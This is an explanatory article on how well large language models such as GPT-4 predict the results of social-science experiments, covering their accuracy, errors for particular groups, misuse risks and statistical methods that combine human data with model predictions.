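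The human data are also less reliable for comparing effects between groups. When a sample is split into two equal groups, each group's effect is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the overall effect, because it is based on half as many people. The difference between the two effects combines both uncertainties, so it is twice as uncertain as the overall effect. Real differences between groups are often small, so chance can easily hide them. The weak correlations are therefore partly due to the limits of the experiments, and they don't show exactly how poorly GPT-4 understands the groups.

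Other research points to a weakness, however. *The AI interviewer* describes a test by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a treatment works better on men than on women. Cui and colleagues also found distorted effect sizes.

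### Other and newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and AI companies have since released several generations of stronger models. The choice of model can matter a great deal, as Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can large language models help predict results*, which compared forecasts for a large experimental study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. This was a single study, so GPT-4's narrow lead over the experts means little.

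In the *Nature* paper, correlations on the archive of 70 experiments also remained high for prominent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The result therefore doesn't depend on one company's product, and other researchers can repeat the predictions even if OpenAI withdraws GPT-4. However, the public demonstration on Hewitt and colleagues' website runs GPT-4o-mini to save money, so its forecasts don't come from the model that produced the main results.

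Researchers can also train a model specifically for this task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and fine-tuned existing models on them. In studies left out of the training, the predictions of their strongest model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human responses. This is a substantial improvement in predicting the spread of answers, but, as with Model B, predictions of treatment effects may not improve equally.

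In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) later tested several models without such training on a well-known survey experiment about how accurate people think information is. They turned each human participant's record into a prompt, had the models answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and ran the same statistical analysis on the human and simulated answers. As in earlier tests, the models reproduced several effects in the right direction. But the sizes of the effects and the patterns of who responded more strongly varied from model to model and did not consistently match the human results.

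This variation makes it risky to apply one model's correction, such as 0.56, to another model. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) judge that silicon sampling sometimes approximates people's behaviour but is unreliable as a replacement for them. They propose keeping human participants in the experiment and using LLM predictions to make its estimates more precise. They also provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between collecting human data and generating predictions.

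## Uses, risks and objections

Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer conclude in the *Nature* paper that LLMs can "augment" experiments, and that predictions should support studies of people, not replace them. This fits their results, because predictions that rank treatments well but double the size of their effects can help someone plan an experiment but can't substitute for its findings.

The researchers used their archives of past experiments to examine three uses (pilot testing, choosing interventions and finding results that need replication) and two risks (bias and misuse). They also asked 460 social scientists what uses and risks they expect. The test of whether a use works is the comparison with real experiments.

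### Pilots, choices and replications

Before an expensive experiment, researchers often run a small pilot study to improve their materials and judge whether the effect is large enough to be worth pursuing. Bickley suggests that LLM forecasts could supplement pilots, for example by simulating how different people respond to several versions of a vaccination message.

Even a flawed forecast can be as accurate as a small pilot study. Suppose a pilot asks a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly split. With 50 people in each of two conditions, the measured effect will typically differ from the true one by about 10 percentage points through chance alone. Reducing this to 5.3 points, the typical error of GPT-4's rescaled predictions in the 2024 working paper, takes about 180 people per condition. But adding people to a pilot keeps reducing its error, while simulating more participants doesn't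 correct a model's systematic errors. A pilot also reveals practical problems, such as a question that people misunderstand or a video that won't load.

The megastudies are the relevant evidence for choosing interventions. GPT-4's correlations were much weaker there, but they can still be useful. If 20 messages had measured effects averaging 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a bell-shaped spread, a message chosen at random would gain 2 points on average. If the working paper's correlation for survey megastudies, 0.47, held within this set, the message with the highest prediction would gain about 2.9 points. At the field correlation of 0.27, it would gain about 2.5. The message with the largest measured effect would show a gain of about 3.9, partly through luck.

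Forecasts of this quality are better for narrowing a list than for choosing the best option. A charity that can afford to test five messages on people could use the predictions to choose which five to test, then use the human results to choose between them. Bickley similarly expects the main benefit to be helping researchers decide where to use scarce human resources.

Predictions might also help researchers choose which published studies to replicate (repeat to see if the result holds), because a result far from the forecast should be more likely to be a fluke. Suppose 30 of 100 published effects are unreliable, and the forecasts disagree with 20 of those 30 and with 14 of the 70 sound ones. Researchers who repeated the 34 disputed studies would find 20 unreliable effects, compared with about 10 if they picked 34 studies at random. Disagreement with a forecast is not enough reason to disbelieve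 a result, though, because the 14 sound effects would probably include some real surprises.

Memorisation is a bigger problem for this use than for the others. A result that needs replication has usually been published, so the model's training data may include it, and the model may predict it whether or not it is true. Researchers can avoid this by using a model whose training data ends before the study was published.

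### Misuse

The researchers found that LLMs could also help someone pick out harmful messages, such as ones likely to put people off vaccination. They told OpenAI and Anthropic three months before releasing their findings and proposed further safeguards. Bickley argues that blocking obviously harmful requests isn't enough, because a model that won't write harmful messages might still help someone choose among existing ones.

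Safeguards of this kind are hard to design. A health agency that wants to know which rumours do the most damage may ask much the same question as someone who wants to spread them. A company's restrictions on its own service also don't apply to people who download an open-weight model. However, the weak correlations in megastudies make the predictions less useful to propagandists and charities alike.

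### Prediction and understanding

Bickley responds directly to the *Nature* paper, while the other critics discussed here mainly address the wider use of simulated people. Bickley's central objection is that predicting how people respond is different from understanding why. The objection draws on the Yale anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett, who warn that AI can give its users "illusions of understanding". Their argument is about science in general. Messeri says in Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026) that their joint work began with the promises made to scientists when LLMs first appeared.

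As evidence, Bickley points out that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but overestimated their effects. This is suggestive at most, since a person who knew exactly why a message works could also overestimate its effect.

Zonghan Li and Feng Ji provide more direct evidence in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They simulated an experiment that tested 11 climate interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Then they rewrote three of the interventions. Some versions only paraphrased the text, while others removed or reversed its persuasive force. When they reversed the force, the predicted effects on belief in climate change and support for climate policy generally fell, as they should. The predicted effects on what people would do for the environment did not change in a consistent direction.

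In the human data, the correlation between climate belief and action was only 0.11, because many people who accept climate change do little about it. Among participants simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from a psychological theory that links values, beliefs and norms. Yet this prompt gave the most accurate treatment effects overall in all three models that Li and Ji tested. Better predictions therefore came with a less realistic relationship between belief and action, which is close to what Bickley warns about. The three models were small and inexpensive, and stronger models may do better.

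The *Nature* paper's main claim is about prediction, so this objection doesn't refute it. Someone choosing between two leaflets may not need to know why one works. The reasons matter more when researchers apply a forecast to a new country, medium or kind of behaviour, where past accuracy is a poorer guide.

### Forecasts and measurements

Recht lists the *Nature* paper in a bibliography but does not discuss it. Recht's doubts are about measurement, and Recht calls LLMs "excellent" at prediction. As an example, Recht cites Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which Recht says shows that LLMs can predict the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

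Public opinion is harder to measure than the result of a trial. An election forecast can eventually be checked against the ballot count, but there is no such count of the people who "agree" with an idea. Recht thinks it is hard to say what the percentages represent even in ordinary polls. Simulated respondents add another difficulty because they hardly vary within a demographic category. Recht jokes that, to an LLM, all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog respond alike, but leaves open whether the model or the questions are at fault.

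The two activities overlap somewhat. Recht notes that pollsters already use predictive models to adjust for the people they fail to reach. But they begin with answers from people, and Pew Research Center, a major American pollster, considers asking real people for their views a core purpose of polling. It has tested AI respondents only to learn about the method, not to report their answers as opinion. Bickley adds that a survey captures a society at a particular moment, while a synthetic sample depends on patterns in the past data used to train the model. Synthetic samples may therefore be least reliable on new issues and fast-moving events.

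Even a predicted treatment effect can be mistaken for a measurement if nobody runs the experiment. For example, a ministry might simulate responses to a tax leaflet, find a predicted gain of 6 points and announce that the leaflet persuades people.

### Distorted groups

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (September 2026) reported for Pew that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and are especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults.

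In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading LLMs with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. Using the models' answers for particular groups was less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, so no single correction would fix the errors.

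These findings concern survey answers, whereas the *Nature* paper concerns treatment effects, and a model's accuracy can differ between the two. Pew found synthetic answers especially inaccurate for Republicans, but GPT-4's predicted effects were, if anything, somewhat more accurate for them. Both can be true, because an effect is a difference between conditions, so errors shared by both conditions cancel out. The studies also used different methods, and Pew's simulated people were digital twins of real respondents. For Black adults, the two studies point the same way, since GPT-4 also predicted effects more accurately for white samples than for Black ones.

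Errors in a model's simulated survey answers can also cause errors in its predicted effects when the model makes an opinion look nearly universal. Suppose a message raises a group's support for a policy from 70 to 78 per cent. If the model stereotypes the group, so that 97 per cent of its simulated members support the policy without the message, the predicted effect can't exceed 3 points, although the real effect is 8.

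Li and Ji found that, across countries, models and prompts, the rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the effects was only 0.10. The language models' simulated answers were about as accurate as those of standard statistical models fitted to human data, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large. Of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini gave the most accurate answers, only Chile, China and Portugal were also among the ten where it estimated effects best.

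Pew's and Ratto's results therefore can't establish how well LLMs predict experiments, but they are a strong reason to check predicted effects separately for each group before relying on them, particularly for groups with few people in a representative sample.

### Repeating the results

Companies can change or retire closed models such as GPT-4 without notice, and Bickley objects that this can make it impossible for other researchers to verify findings based on them. This is a serious problem for any study that depends on one company's service, though the *Nature* paper's results with open-weight models partly address it.

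Later models may have been trained on the *Nature* paper and the experiments in its archive, so a high score on those 70 experiments will be weaker evidence of predictive ability with each generation. To test new models fairly, researchers will need a steady supply of experiments whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. Trials published in 2026, like those Vivalt used, can serve this purpose for models trained on earlier data.

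### Valid conclusions from people and predictions

*This human study did not involve human subjects*, a paper from February 2026, addresses the statistical risk of substituting language models for people. An experiment on a random sample of people supports valid conclusions about the population, with a known margin of error. Simulated participants do not provide that margin because they are not a sample of the population.

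Adding more simulated participants makes a model's errors harder to notice. Suppose a message actually raises support by 2 points, but a model's simulated participants show a rise of 4. With 100,000 of them, the usual formula would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3.4 to 4.6 points. The interval is narrow but excludes the true effect, because the formula accounts for chance but not for the model's errors.

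The choice of prompt creates further uncertainty. Li and Ji tried a prompt that included examples of answers from similar people. It produced the most accurate individual answers in all three models, so a researcher without treatment results would have preferred it. But it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the average error in the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. The *Nature* paper reduces this risk by averaging over many prompts.

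Van Loon and Kanopka offer a way to use predictions without giving up valid inference. They study several estimators, which are formulas for calculating an effect from data, that combine human answers with model predictions. One family, called prediction-powered, works in two steps. Researchers average the predictions for a large sample of profiles from the population. They then add the average error that the model made on the human participants in the same experiment:

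corrected average = average prediction for the population + average of (human answer − prediction for that person)

They do this separately for the treatment and control conditions, then subtract. The invented figures below show support for a policy.

| | Treatment | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants' answers | 45% | 40% | 5 points |
| Predictions for those participants | 58% | 49% | 9 points |
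| Predictions for the population | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Corrected averages | 47% | 41% | 6 points |

In the treatment condition, the predictions for the human participants are 13 points too high, so the corrected average is 60 − 13 = 47 per cent. This correction removes the model's exaggeration and brings the estimate within 1 point of the human result of 5 points. The remaining difference adjusts for chance, because the model predicts slightly less support among the people who happened to be in the treatment group than in the population as a whole.

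The gain in precision depends on the correlation between each person's answer and the prediction for that person. With plentiful predictions and the best weighting, the proportional reduction in human participants needed is about the square of this correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 reduces the number by 9 per cent and 0.5 reduces it by 25 per cent. The *Nature* paper's high correlations can't be used in this calculation because they compare average effects across experiments, not individual people's answers. An LLM can be very good at predicting average effects but mediocre at predicting individual answers, in which case the reduction would be modest. Van Loon and Kanopka work out when each estimator improves precision.

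The correction also works only if the human answers come from people. If bots supply them, researchers will be correcting one model's output with another's. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month in open online panels by completing surveys at a dollar each. In Pew's own panel, where each person has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, the same scheme would earn about $22.

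Training models on past experiments, as Kolluri and colleagues did, complements van Loon and Kanopka's approach, because a model that predicts individuals better would further reduce the number of human participants needed. Given Li and Ji's results, researchers should also test whether such models predict treatment effects in experiments left out of the training.
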